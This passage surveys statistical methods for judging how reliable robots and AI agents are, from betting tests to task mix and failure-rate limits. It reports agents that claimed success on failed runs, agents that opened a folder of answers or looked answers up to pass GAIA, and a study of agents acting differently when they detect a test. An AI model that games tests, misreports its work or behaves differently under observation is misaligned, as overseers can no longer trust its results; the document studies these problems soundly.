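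Wald's ratio is one such bet. It pays $1.042 per dollar if the delivery succeeds and 20 cents if it fails. For a robot with a 5% failure rate, the average return is 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.20 = $1. The average is lower for a robot that fails more often, so the bettor can expect a profit only if the robot fails less than 5% of the time.

If $K_t$ is the money held after $t$ deliveries and the claim is true, then

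$$\Pr\left[\,K_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{for some } t\,\right] \le \alpha .$$

This is Ville's inequality. For $\alpha = 0.05$, a bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20, however long they play. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes that Ville called the result the theorem of gamblers' ruin.

The proof uses the fact that no rule for when to quit can make a fair game profitable on average. Suppose the bettor starts with $1 and quits on reaching $20. If they had a 10% chance of getting there, they would end with at least 0.10 × $20 = $2 on average, which is more than they started with. So the chance is at most one in twenty. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that this holds for every stopping rule because the bettor's money never falls below zero. A bettor who could borrow without limit could make a fair game profitable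 by doubling their stake after each loss until they won.

So a hospital can check the balance after every delivery and approve the robot once the balance reaches $20. With Wald's bet, that takes 73 clean deliveries, one more than before, because the limit is now 20 instead of 19. If the hospital runs out of time with the balance at $12, it can resume testing from there next month.

The fixed plan of 59 clean deliveries is also a betting strategy. A bettor who stakes everything on each delivery succeeding multiplies their money by 1/0.95 with each success, turning $1 into $20.60 after 59 successes, but a single failure leaves them with nothing. Wald's bettor holds some money back, so their winnings grow more slowly but they can recover from a failure. Bettors may change their strategy as they learn about the robot, provided they fix each bet before the delivery it concerns.

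Testers cannot discard a bad run and start again with a new dollar, because each restart gives an unreliable robot another 5% chance of passing, just as each extra look at the results does with an ordinary bound.

A small balance does not show that the robot is unreliable, because the bettor may have bet too cautiously. Chugg and colleagues give the extreme example of a bet that always returns exactly the amount staked, and so provides no evidence. To reject a robot with the same confidence, the hospital needs a second bettor, who bets against the claim that the failure rate is at most 1%. This bettor uses the inverse of Wald's ratio, which returns five times their money after each failure and about 96 cents on the dollar after each success.

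Testers can also multiply e-values from different tests. If one hospital stops with $4 and a second, encouraged by that result, runs its own deliveries and ends with $6, their combined evidence is worth $24. That is enough to approve the robot, although neither hospital's evidence would be enough alone. This assumes the robot has the same failure rate in both buildings.

Betting also gives upper bounds that remain valid under constant checking. Imagine a separate bettor for every possible failure rate, each betting that the true rate is lower. At any moment, the upper bound is the rate above which every bettor has reached $20. The resulting series of bounds, called a confidence sequence, satisfies

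$$\Pr[\,p \le \bar p_t \ \text{for every } t\,] \ge 0.95 ,$$

whereas an ordinary bound makes this promise for a single $t$ chosen in advance. The stronger promise costs something. If each bettor spreads their dollar evenly over all the lower failure rates, the upper bound after 50 clean deliveries is 8.6%, compared with 5.8% for the fixed plan.

Better bets give tighter bounds. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses a set of simulators to choose the bets, and shifts money towards the simulators that best predict the real robot. A poor simulator can loosen the bound but cannot make it invalid. The paper's intervals were about 52% narrower than those of other methods, and about 32% narrower with 30 trials or fewer.

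These methods are cautious because they allow for a test that never ends. In simulations in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, betting tests that allowed a 5% error rate found a false difference only about 2% of the time. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a tester who commits to a maximum number of trials can use a limit lower than $1/\alpha$. People who test robots nearly always have such a maximum.

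### Comparing a new agent with an old one

STEP, a test that Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) describe in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, takes advantage of this. It compares two robot policies, old and new, by running them in pairs of trials up to a maximum of $N_{\max}$ each. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the success rates of the old and new policies, the aim is to find the stopping rule that solves

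$$\min\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,n_{\text{stop}} + c\,\beta\,\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p_1 \le p_0}\Pr[\text{declare the new policy better}] \le \alpha, \quad n_{\text{stop}} \le N_{\max}.$$

Here $n_{\text{stop}}$ is the number of trials per policy, $\beta$ is the chance of missing a real improvement, and $c$ is the number of trials worth running to avoid a miss. The average is over cases where the new policy is better. The limit on false claims must hold for every pair of success rates where it is not better.

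After each pair of trials, the tester can accept the new policy as better, reject it as worse, or continue. The decision depends only on the number of trials and each policy's successes so far. Snyder and colleagues calculate in advance which combinations of these counts justify stopping. They raise the cumulative permitted error by $\alpha/N_{\max}$ with each trial, and at each step mark as many combinations as possible for stopping without exceeding it. This approximately solves the problem above, and the tester only has to look up the current counts.

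The first test of STEP used simulated successes and failures for 45 pairs of success rates, with 5,000 runs per pair and a maximum of 500 trials. Barnard's test, a standard method for a fixed number of trials, exceeded its 5% error limit when applied after every trial. STEP stayed within the limit, as did two other sequential methods: a betting test and a method by Tze Leung Lai that approximates success rates with a bell curve. When the policies' success rates differed by only 10 percentage points, the betting test missed more real improvements than STEP did.

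Snyder and colleagues then applied the three methods to records of robots handling objects. The table shows how many trials per policy each method needed, with a permitted error of 5% for the real robots and 1% for each simulated task.

| Task | Success rates | Maximum | STEP | Lai | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel (real) | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 | 17 | 20 |
| Clean up a spill (real) | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
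| Put a carrot on a plate (real) | 68% and 76% | 100 | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Put a spoon on a towel (simulated) | 8% and 39% | 500 | 36 | 36 | 33 |
| Put an eggplant in a basket (simulated) | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 | 125 | 192 |
| Stack a cube (simulated) | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 | 417 | 329 |

The spill task compared one policy on unfamiliar and familiar objects, and the other tasks compared two policies. Across the three simulated tasks, STEP needed a total of 392 trials per policy. That is 32% fewer (the headline figure) than the 578 needed by Lai's method, which is also sequential, and 74% fewer than running all 500 trials on each task. Most of STEP's advantage over the other sequential methods came from the cube-stacking task, where success was very rare. On easy comparisons, the three methods needed about the same number of trials.

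The carrot task shows how much data a close comparison needs. One policy succeeded 8 percentage points more often than the other over 100 trials each, and no method could determine which was better. If the observed success rates were the true ones, Snyder and colleagues estimate that the test would need a maximum of about 500 trials. Robot researchers commonly run 10 to 60. An undecided result does not show that two policies are equally good.

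Scoring partial success can settle a comparison sooner. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) developed N-SCORE, a betting test that accepts any score between 0 and 1. On five simulated tasks, N-SCORE needed 598 trials in total when the scores counted completed subtasks, while STEP needed 1,280 with pass-or-fail scores. When both used pass-or-fail scores, STEP needed fewer trials. But average partial credit, like average reward, can favour the less reliable robot.

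Five candidate robots make ten pairs to compare, and dividing the permitted error equally among the pairs makes every comparison slower. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) instead passes a pair's share of the error to the remaining pairs once the evidence settles that pair. It also concentrates trials on the comparisons where they are likely to be most useful. On real robots, it needed up to 50% fewer trials than other methods with the same guarantee.

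### Better is not the same as good enough

A hospital cannot decide whether to rely on a new robot only by comparing it with the old one. In the cube-stacking task, STEP correctly identified the better policy with a permitted error of 1%, but that policy still failed 97% of the time. The better towel-folding policy failed 4 times in 50 trials, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 17.4%. A hospital could be confident that this policy was an improvement and still have good reason to refuse it. A new delivery robot could also meet the requirement without being better than the old one.

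To learn whether a robot is good enough, the hospital has to compare the robot's failure rate with a fixed limit. It can use Wald's test, a bet against that limit or a confidence sequence. Comparing one robot with another is more useful to a developer choosing between versions, or to a hospital that already has an acceptable robot and is considering an update.

*You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent repeatedly retrains and tests robot policies, with separate tests for promoting a new version and for ending the process. A new version replaces the current best only if it outperforms it by a required margin. The process ends only when a version reaches a fixed target on a separate set of trials that the system does not use until then. After one version was promoted on a borderline result, Yu raised the required margin by half. In tests, this cut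 false promotions from between 0.005 and 0.021 per run to 0.001.

However, avoiding false promotions did not make the system good at picking the best version. In the one series of versions that Yu examined, taking the last version gave a success rate 5.6 to 10 percentage points higher than any method that chose by test results.

### Removing luck from the score

Testers can also stop sooner if each trial provides more information. In poker, an agent may win a hand because it played well or because it had good cards, and the luck can take thousands of hands to average out. Li and colleagues combine confidence sequences with AIVAT, an existing method that subtracts much of the luck from each result.

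AIVAT uses an estimate of how much each situation in the game is worth to the agent. Whenever chance decides something, such as which cards the agent receives, it compares what happened with the average over everything that could have happened:

$$\text{corrected result} = \text{result} + \sum\left(\text{average value of the possible outcomes} - \text{value of the actual outcome}\right).$$

Suppose a pair of aces is worth 4 big blinds (the standard unit of stakes) and the average deal is worth nothing. AIVAT then subtracts 4 big blinds from the result of an agent that receives aces, and adds something to the result of one that receives poor cards. It makes the same correction for the agent's own random choices, such as whether to bluff. Because the odds are known, the corrections average out to zero even if the estimated values are wrong, although poor estimates remove less luck. AIVAT does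 not correct for the opponent's choices, because the tester does not know their odds.

Li and colleagues' version, AV-AIVAT, improves these estimates during the test. The correction for each hand may use only data from earlier hands, because otherwise a hand's result could influence its own correction, which might bias the average.

They applied it to 71,439 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, played by 15 configurations of language-model agents. The correction reduced the variance of the results by a median factor of 54. Estimating an agent's average winnings to within 1 big blind per hand required a median of 74 times as many hands without the correction. Each hand cost 7 to 30 cents in computing, so the correction can save a lot of money.

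The 74-fold saving depends on an approximate confidence sequence, whose 95% guarantee holds only in the limit of very long tests. When Li and colleagues checked it on corrected results with no real advantage, it falsely indicated an advantage in 12.4% of runs instead of the intended 5%. With a confidence sequence designed to be exact for any number of hands, the saving was only 1.37-fold.

The exact method gains so little because it has to allow for the largest possible win or loss. If results lie between $-B$ and $B$, the margin of error after $t$ hands cannot be smaller than

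$$\frac{4B\ln(2/\alpha)}{t}.$$

A player can lose up to 200 big blinds in a hand, so reaching a margin of 1 takes at least 2,951 hands, no matter how much luck the correction removes. The factor of 1.37 is not fully guaranteed either, because nobody has proved that the corrected results stay within 200 big blinds. Li and colleagues proved such a limit for Leduc hold'em, a much smaller poker game. In that game, the exact sequence excluded the true average at some point in 2 of 400 uncorrected runs and in none of the 400 corrected runs.

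A hospital could correct for luck in the same way when it knows the odds. For example, if it chooses the time of each trial delivery at random, it can correct for drawing an unusual number of quiet nights. But this would save very few trials. The robot from the first section fails on 1 delivery in 1,000 at night and 1 in 20 during visiting hours, and makes half of its deliveries in each period. Even if the hospital knew both rates exactly, correcting for the time of day would remove only about 2% of the variance. Nearly all of the variance comes from which particular deliveries fail, and the hospital doesn't know the odds it would need to correct for that.

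## Trials that are related to each other or unlike real use

The bounds in the previous two sections assume that the trials are independent and drawn from the conditions of use, that someone notices every failure, and that the agent put into use is the same one that was tested. The calculation gives the same bound even if one of these assumptions is false. For example, 299 deliveries without a failure give an upper bound of 1% whether the robot made them throughout the hospital or in one empty corridor over a weekend.

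### Repeated runs of the same task

Suppose the hospital picks 10 delivery tasks at random from the thousands that its wards generate, each with its own route, load and time of day, and the robot runs each one 100 times. The 1,000 results are not independent, because runs of the same task tend to end the same way. If the robot can't get through the fire door on one route, it will keep failing there, and the hospital will learn almost nothing from the hundredth failure that it didn't learn from the first. Repeated successes on an easy task add just as little.

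How much the repeats are worth depends on the intraclass correlation, $\rho$. This is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks, as opposed to differences between runs of the same task. If $\rho$ is 0, all tasks are equally hard and a repeat is as informative as a new task. If it is 1, the robot either always succeeds or always fails at a given task, and repeats add nothing. With $m$ runs of each task, the variance of the observed failure rate exceeds that of independent trials by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

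$$\text{design effect} = 1+(m-1)\rho, \qquad \text{effective trials} = \frac{\text{total runs}}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

For $m = 100$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is 50.5, so the 1,000 runs provide about as much information as 20 independent trials. Running each task a million times would barely help, because the effective number of trials can never exceed the number of tasks divided by $\rho$, which is $10/0.5 = 20$.

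A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for software agents. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the same questions up to 64 times. The correlation between repeats ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, whose tasks require web browsing and calculation, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The researchers consider a high correlation desirable because it means the agent behaves consistently, but it also means that repeats provide less information for estimating a failure rate.

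They also show how to divide a fixed number of runs among tasks. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs of the same task, running each of 100 tasks 4 times gives a standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate) 68% smaller than running each of 10 tasks 40 times.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, work this out for agents in general. They arrange results in three levels: scenarios such as retail or healthcare, tasks within a scenario, and runs of a task. If $v$ is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and $q$ is the average variance between runs of one task, then the average over $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each has the variance

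$$\frac{v}{M}+\frac{q}{MN}.$$

More runs reduce only the second term. This is the design effect in another form, with $\rho = v/(v+q)$.

Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with success rates anywhere between 0 and 1, and ran each task 20 times. The estimated success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points when all 400 runs were treated as independent and 7.3 when they were grouped by task. The 400 runs therefore gave only as much information as about 47 independent trials. The same calculation applies when tasks are grouped by site, so a robot that has worked in two hospitals provides a sample of two hospitals, however many tasks it did in each.

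A clean record makes the problem harder because $\rho$ can't be estimated from identical results. A hospital that borrows a value of 0.5 from similar robots could treat 1,000 clean runs spread across 10 tasks as 20 clean trials, for an upper bound of about 13.9%. If it assumes nothing about $\rho$, it has to count each task as one trial, which raises the bound to 25.9%. Treating the runs as independent would give 0.3%.

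This applies only to tasks the robot has not yet tried. If the 10 tasks are the only ones it will ever do, repeating them gives the right evidence, and enough repeats will make the estimate as precise as the hospital wants.

Tasks can also resemble each other without being identical. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, many tasks are variants of one scenario, so the uncertainty calculation uses the 146 underlying scenarios instead of the individual tasks. A hospital can likewise base its calculation on groups of deliveries that have something in common, such as the day, the ward or the attendant who followed the robot.

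### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The spread of failures across tasks also matters to the people who use the agent. An agent's pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks. Its pass^k is the chance that $k$ attempts at the same task all succeed, again averaged over tasks. If the agent succeeds at task $i$ with probability $p_i$, then

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i^{\,k}.$$

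Suppose robot A always succeeds at half of the tasks and always fails at the rest, while robot B has a 50% chance of success on every run of every task.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt (pass@1) | 50% | 50% |
| Eight successes in a row (pass^8) | 50% | 0.4% |
| At least one success in eight attempts | 50% | 99.6% |

Robot A is dependable on half of the hospital's tasks and robot B on none. Retries would make up for robot B's failures, but only if someone notices each failure and the failed attempts do no harm.

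Raising the average success rate to the eighth power gives 0.4% for both robots, which is wrong for robot A. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) points out that this shortcut works only if the runs are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real agents can be very far from meeting those conditions. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, with 20 runs of each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have succeeded in all 20 runs on about 0.03% of tasks, but it did so on 47.5%. On the other tasks it failed about 64% of the time. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of runs, only 9 points lower, but it succeeded in all 20 runs on only 17.6% of tasks, so it had many more tasks where some runs succeeded and others failed.

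To estimate pass^k for a task with $c$ successes in $n$ runs, testers calculate the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded:

$$\binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

For 10 successes in 20 runs and $k = 5$, this gives 1.6%. Raising the observed 50% success rate to the fifth power gives 3.1%. Milletarì and Kundu show that this second method overestimates on average because it can count the same successful run more than once.

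A single run per task can't show how much an agent's results vary between attempts. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents passed 24 tasks at least once in five repeats, but passed only 12 of them every time. Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds also hides this variation. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) gave 19 models five attempts at each of 467 tasks. The models solved between 85% and 92% of tasks at least once, but the share they solved all five times ranged much more widely, from 42% to 86%.

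An agent that solves more tasks consistently can still succeed less often on a single attempt. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of difficult programming tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 47 tasks at least once in five runs and GPT-6 Astra solved 36, but GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks in all five runs and Claude Opus 5.5 solved only 9. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 26.6% of single attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%, so the paper's suggestion of GPT-6 Astra for users who need a single attempt to be right seems mistaken. GPT-6 Astra has the advantage only if its users can identify the tasks it handles reliably and give it no others.

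### When the mix of tasks differs

The overall failure rate weights each type of task by its share of the work, so a change in the mix of tasks can reverse the ranking of two agents.

On the tasks of Li, Ko and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same overall success rates, 66.5% and 65.4%. But GPT-5.4 did much better on travel bookings, and Claude Opus 5 did better on IT and personnel requests from employees. A hotel group might want one agent for both jobs.

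| Failure rate | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bookings | 50.1% | 31.9% |
| Staff requests | 33.8% | 45.4% |
| 20% bookings, 80% staff requests | 37.1% | 42.7% |
| 80% bookings, 20% staff requests | 46.8% | 34.6% |

The ranking reverses once bookings make up more than 39% of the work. The failure rates in the first two rows each have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the true crossover could be well above or below 39%.

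The mix also changes the upper bound that a clean record supports. Suppose the delivery robot made 269 of its 299 clean deliveries at night and only 30 during visiting hours, because the attendant preferred quiet corridors. In use, half of its deliveries will fall in visiting hours. Thirty clean deliveries are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, so the robot could fail that often in visiting hours and never at night. The correct upper bound on its overall failure rate is therefore half of 9.5%, or about 4.8%, instead of 1%.

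Task length can matter as much as task type. Khanal and colleagues tested 10 open models on tasks that would take a person anywhere from under five minutes to over two hours. In programming, the average score for partly or fully completed work fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A test with short tasks would have predicted performance on long ones fairly well in document processing but badly in programming.

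Often the buyer does not know the future mix exactly. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, handle this by giving each type of task a range of possible shares. If a log of $M$ past tasks contains $m_k$ of type $k$, the range is

$$\frac{m_k}{M+s} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{m_k+s}{M+s},$$

where a larger $s$ makes the assessment more cautious. With $s = 2$, a log with 20 visiting-hours deliveries out of 50 gives a range of 38% to 42%. That range allows for different priors but not for chance in so short a log. An ordinary 95% interval for 20 out of 50 runs from 26% to 55%, and a cautious hospital should use the wider one.

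Their case study tested a system in which three language models read a web page about a chemical and vote on which official hazard warnings apply to it. Instead of using a log, they assumed that 20% of chemicals would have one warning and 80% would have several. Under that assumption, they put the vote's failure rate between 3.6% and 6.2%, and that of the best single model, GPT-5-mini, between 0.05% and 3.6%. Adding two weaker models therefore gave no clear benefit. When they let the share of single-warning chemicals vary from 5% to 35%, the vote's range widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points, so most of the uncertainty came from limited testing rather than from the uncertain mix.

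The testing was even more limited than these ranges suggest. The study ran each model ten times on each of nine chemicals, and Tunctürk and colleagues put the effective number of trials between 9 and 267. All seven of Gemini-2.5-Flash's failures came from one chemical. When the researchers counted each chemical once, the range for GPT-5-mini was 0.4% to 33.5%, and the range for the vote was 4.8% to 40.7%. These ranges overlap so much that the study can't show which is more reliable.

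### Varying the conditions on purpose

A tester can also deliberately change the conditions to see what makes an agent fail. Rabanser and colleagues did this with their 15 language models. They group the qualities described in the first section into four dimensions: consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety. They used 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. They ran each agent on every task five times, then tested it with five rewordings of each instruction, tools that failed with a probability of 20%, and tools with different names and data formats.

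The consistency score for a task with an observed success rate of $\hat p$ is $(2\hat p-1)^2$. With five runs, it is 0.04 if three succeed, 0.36 if four do and 1 if all have the same result, so an agent that always fails also scores 1. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate model succeeded on 17% of tasks and scored 0.80 for consistency, while a model with 71% accuracy scored 0.71. The score is useful alongside a failure rate but can't replace it.

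Reliability lagged behind accuracy on both benchmarks, but more so on GAIA, where overall reliability hardly rose in 24 months of model releases. On τ-bench it rose moderately. Across the 15 models, accuracy ranged from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Part of this difference is due to the scoring, since robustness scores were already between 0.84 and 0.99 and had little room to improve. The agents handled broken tools well but had more trouble with reworded instructions, and some models were much more sensitive to rewording than others. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

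GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, among the newest models in that study, were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Later models repeat their successes more consistently, at least on some tests. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all four runs on 76.8% of tasks, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 did so on 91.5%. If success requires getting every run right on every variant of a task, the figures drop to 47.3% and 73.7%. These results measure only consistency, so they don't show whether the later models have improved in the other three dimensions.

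### Failures that nobody notices

A bound on the failure rate reflects only the failures the tester records. Li, Ko and colleagues checked the final state of the database after every run and found that some agents had made a valid change to the wrong record or entered the wrong status. Such errors made up 10% of failures on average, and 28% for the model o3-pro. Some agents still reported completing the task, so a tester who relied on their closing messages would have scored those runs as successes.

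If the checks catch only a share $s$ of all failures, the hospital has to divide its upper bound by $s$. After 299 deliveries with no recorded failures, the bound is 1% if the checks catch everything and 2% if they catch half. The checks may catch less than half of the cases where medicine reaches the wrong patient, since the mistake may go unnoticed until the next day.

Mistakes in a test can make an agent look better or worse than it is. An earlier audit found wrong answers or ambiguous instructions in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy was higher without the faulty tasks, because the test had been marking some correct work as failure. On GAIA, agents could pass without solving the tasks. The Princeton team discovered that agents could open a folder containing the correct answers, and that many had looked up the answers on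 public websites. The team closed both loopholes before publishing its final results.

### When the agent changes after the test

A vendor may update the robot's software a week after the robot passes, and the trials then apply to a version no longer in use. If the update comes during the test, after 150 of the 299 clean deliveries, only the other 149 test the new version, and they give an upper bound of 2%. The hospital can count the earlier deliveries only if it has good reason to believe the update did not make the robot worse.

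An update can raise an agent's average success rate while making it worse at some tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training on business tasks. Its average success rate rose in all five areas of business, by 4 to 15 percentage points. On individual tasks, the observed success rate rose for 291 of the 507 and fell for 126. Some of the falls must be due to chance, since each version ran each task only 20 times. The change was statistically clear for 164 tasks, counting both improvements and declines. A hospital that updates its agent should check its most important deliveries separately, because the update could introduce a fault in one of them even if the average improves.

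Buyers may not know that an agent has changed. Tunctürk and colleagues reached two of their three models through general names instead of dated versions, so the providers could have replaced those models without notice. They recommend repeating the assessment whenever the model, its instructions or the mix of tasks changes. Rabanser and colleagues would also retest at regular intervals, because the databases and tools around an agent change even when the agent does not.

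### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also behave differently in a test, without any intent to deceive, because some feature distinguishes the test from real use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, imagines an agent that has to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has blue guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half of the layouts in real use. An agent that has only learned to follow guardrails would pass every test and then fail on bridges without them. Another agent might take the safe path where it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut where it doesn't, and its test results would look the same as the first agent's.

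Real tests contain such clues. The file paths given to agents included the name of the GAIA benchmark until the Princeton team removed it. A delivery robot's cameras might pick up the attendant walking behind it.

From such cases, Santos-Grueiro argues that tests of behaviour cannot verify an agent's underlying values. The argument has three premises:

1. A test observes the agent in a limited set of situations.
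2. Agents can respond to clues that they are in a test.
3. Two agents with different values could act identically in every tested situation and differently elsewhere.

If all three hold, both agents are equally likely to produce any given test record, so no rule based on the record can identify the agent better than guessing would. More trials of the same sort would not help.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since nobody can test every conversation or every corridor. Santos-Grueiro supports the second by training a small language model to respond to such clues, which proves that agents like this can exist but not that they are common. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third premise, and follows from it almost by definition. The proof doesn't require the agents to recognise a test, so the second premise only makes it more plausible that such a pair exists.

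The best reply is that a hospital can rely on a robot without identifying its values. It needs to know how often the robot will fail, and for that the robot only has to behave the same way in tests as in use. Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much the two can differ. Let $I$ be the information that the agent's observations give it about whether it is in a test, and let $V$ be the largest difference between test and use in the probability of any behaviour. Then

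$$V \le \sqrt{2I}.$$

If nothing the robot senses distinguishes a test from ordinary work, $I$ is zero and the robot cannot behave differently in the two, whatever the robot's values. But to guarantee a difference of at most 1 percentage point, $I$ must be no more than 0.00005 nats, whereas a perfect clue would give 0.69 nats.

A hospital can come close to this by selecting deliveries at random from the robot's ordinary work and examining them afterwards. Nothing marks a delivery as a test while the robot is making it. However, the robot has to start work before the evidence is complete. If an attendant accompanies every delivery during that period and none later, the robot could use the attendant's presence to tell when it is being tested. The evidence also covers only situations that have already come up, so a random check of deliveries in June would miss a robot that behaves differently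 over Christmas.

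## Very low failure rates and what earlier evidence adds

Even if the hospital's trials are independent, match the robot's ordinary work and catch every failure, the hospital can't practically run enough of them to show that the errors it fears most are rare enough. A robot that makes 200 deliveries a day and leaves medicine with the wrong patient once in 10,000 deliveries would do so about seven times a year. The hospital might want a rate of one in a million instead. Showing that with 95% confidence takes almost 3 million deliveries without such an error, or about 41 years of work at 200 a day.

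### Why testing alone falls short

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for critical systems in civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement isn't excessive. If 1,000 aircraft each flew for 30 years with a system that only just met it, there would still be about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

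They asked what a period without failures allows a tester to predict. Suppose a system fails at random at a constant but unknown rate per hour. The tester describes their belief about that rate with a gamma distribution, whose two parameters work roughly like a record of $a$ failures in $b$ hours. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability that the system runs for another $t$ hours without one is

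$$\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^{a}.$$

A tester who knows almost nothing beforehand can set $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, which reduces this to

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, the result is one half. So 1,000 hours without a failure give only an even chance of another 1,000, and an even chance of a billion failure-free hours would take a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. A strong prior changes the result, but the result then depends almost entirely on the prior. With $a = 1$, a tester who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million has to start with $b = 999{,}000$, which means already believing almost exactly what the test was supposed to show.

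Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) by calculating how long a test would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight fails about once in 10 billion hours. Seeing one failure would take 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

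Fixing faults as they appear can take too long to reach a very low failure rate. Common faults show up early and rare ones late, so each improvement takes longer than the one before. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement in a program whose probability of failure per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% as its developers removed faults. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

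Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the output that most of them agree on. If two versions each failed independently once in 10,000 uses, they would fail together once in 100 million. But some situations are harder than others, so when one version fails, the other is more likely than usual to fail too. In experiments, the combined programs were more reliable than single versions, but much less reliable than independence would imply. Measuring how often the versions fail together would take as much testing as this approach was meant to save.

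The limit is less severe when testers can run a system much faster than it runs in real use. By Butler and Finelli's calculation, a program that receives one input a month, and needs a tenth of a second to process it, could meet the aircraft requirement after about 16 days of testing. Testers can't save time this way with a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second, or with a robot in a real corridor. Looking back two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic and the automatic check for failures is correct, which the next section discusses. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected a common reading of their work, that nobody can establish a failure rate below some fixed figure such as 1 in 10,000. The limit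 depends on the system and on the evidence available about it.

A buyer can also accept a higher failure rate from the agent if a separate check catches some of its mistakes. Under British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, assessors could never assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate protection. The hospital could have nurses scan the patient's wristband at each handover. If the scan catches 99 out of 100 wrong deliveries, the robot's error rate needs to be only 1 in 10,000 instead of one in a million, and 30,000 deliveries without an error, or five months' work, would show that. This assumes that the scan works as well on the robot's mistakes as on any others. If both tend to go wrong when two patients share a name, the combined failure rate will be worse.

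### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, started from the 32,719 road deaths in the United States in 2013, which came to 1.09 per 100 million miles. They treated each mile as a trial and used the zero-failure formula from the section on fixed numbers of trials:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275\text{ million miles}.$$

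If autonomous cars drove about 275 million miles without a death, that would show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no worse than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

The figure is a minimum because it allows no deaths, and even cars with half the human death rate would pass only 22% of the time. Safer cars need a much longer test to be likely to pass. If their true death rate is 20% below the human rate, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. Detecting a 5% difference with the same probability requires 215 billion miles.

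Injuries are far more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so testing for a 20% difference in the injury rate takes only 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also warn that the human benchmark changes over time. American roads had 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, so a car that just matched the drivers of that year would have had a much higher death rate than the drivers of 2013.

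### What Waymo's record supports

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles in five American metropolitan areas with no human driver in the car. In its safety data, Waymo compares these miles with human driving in the same places.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
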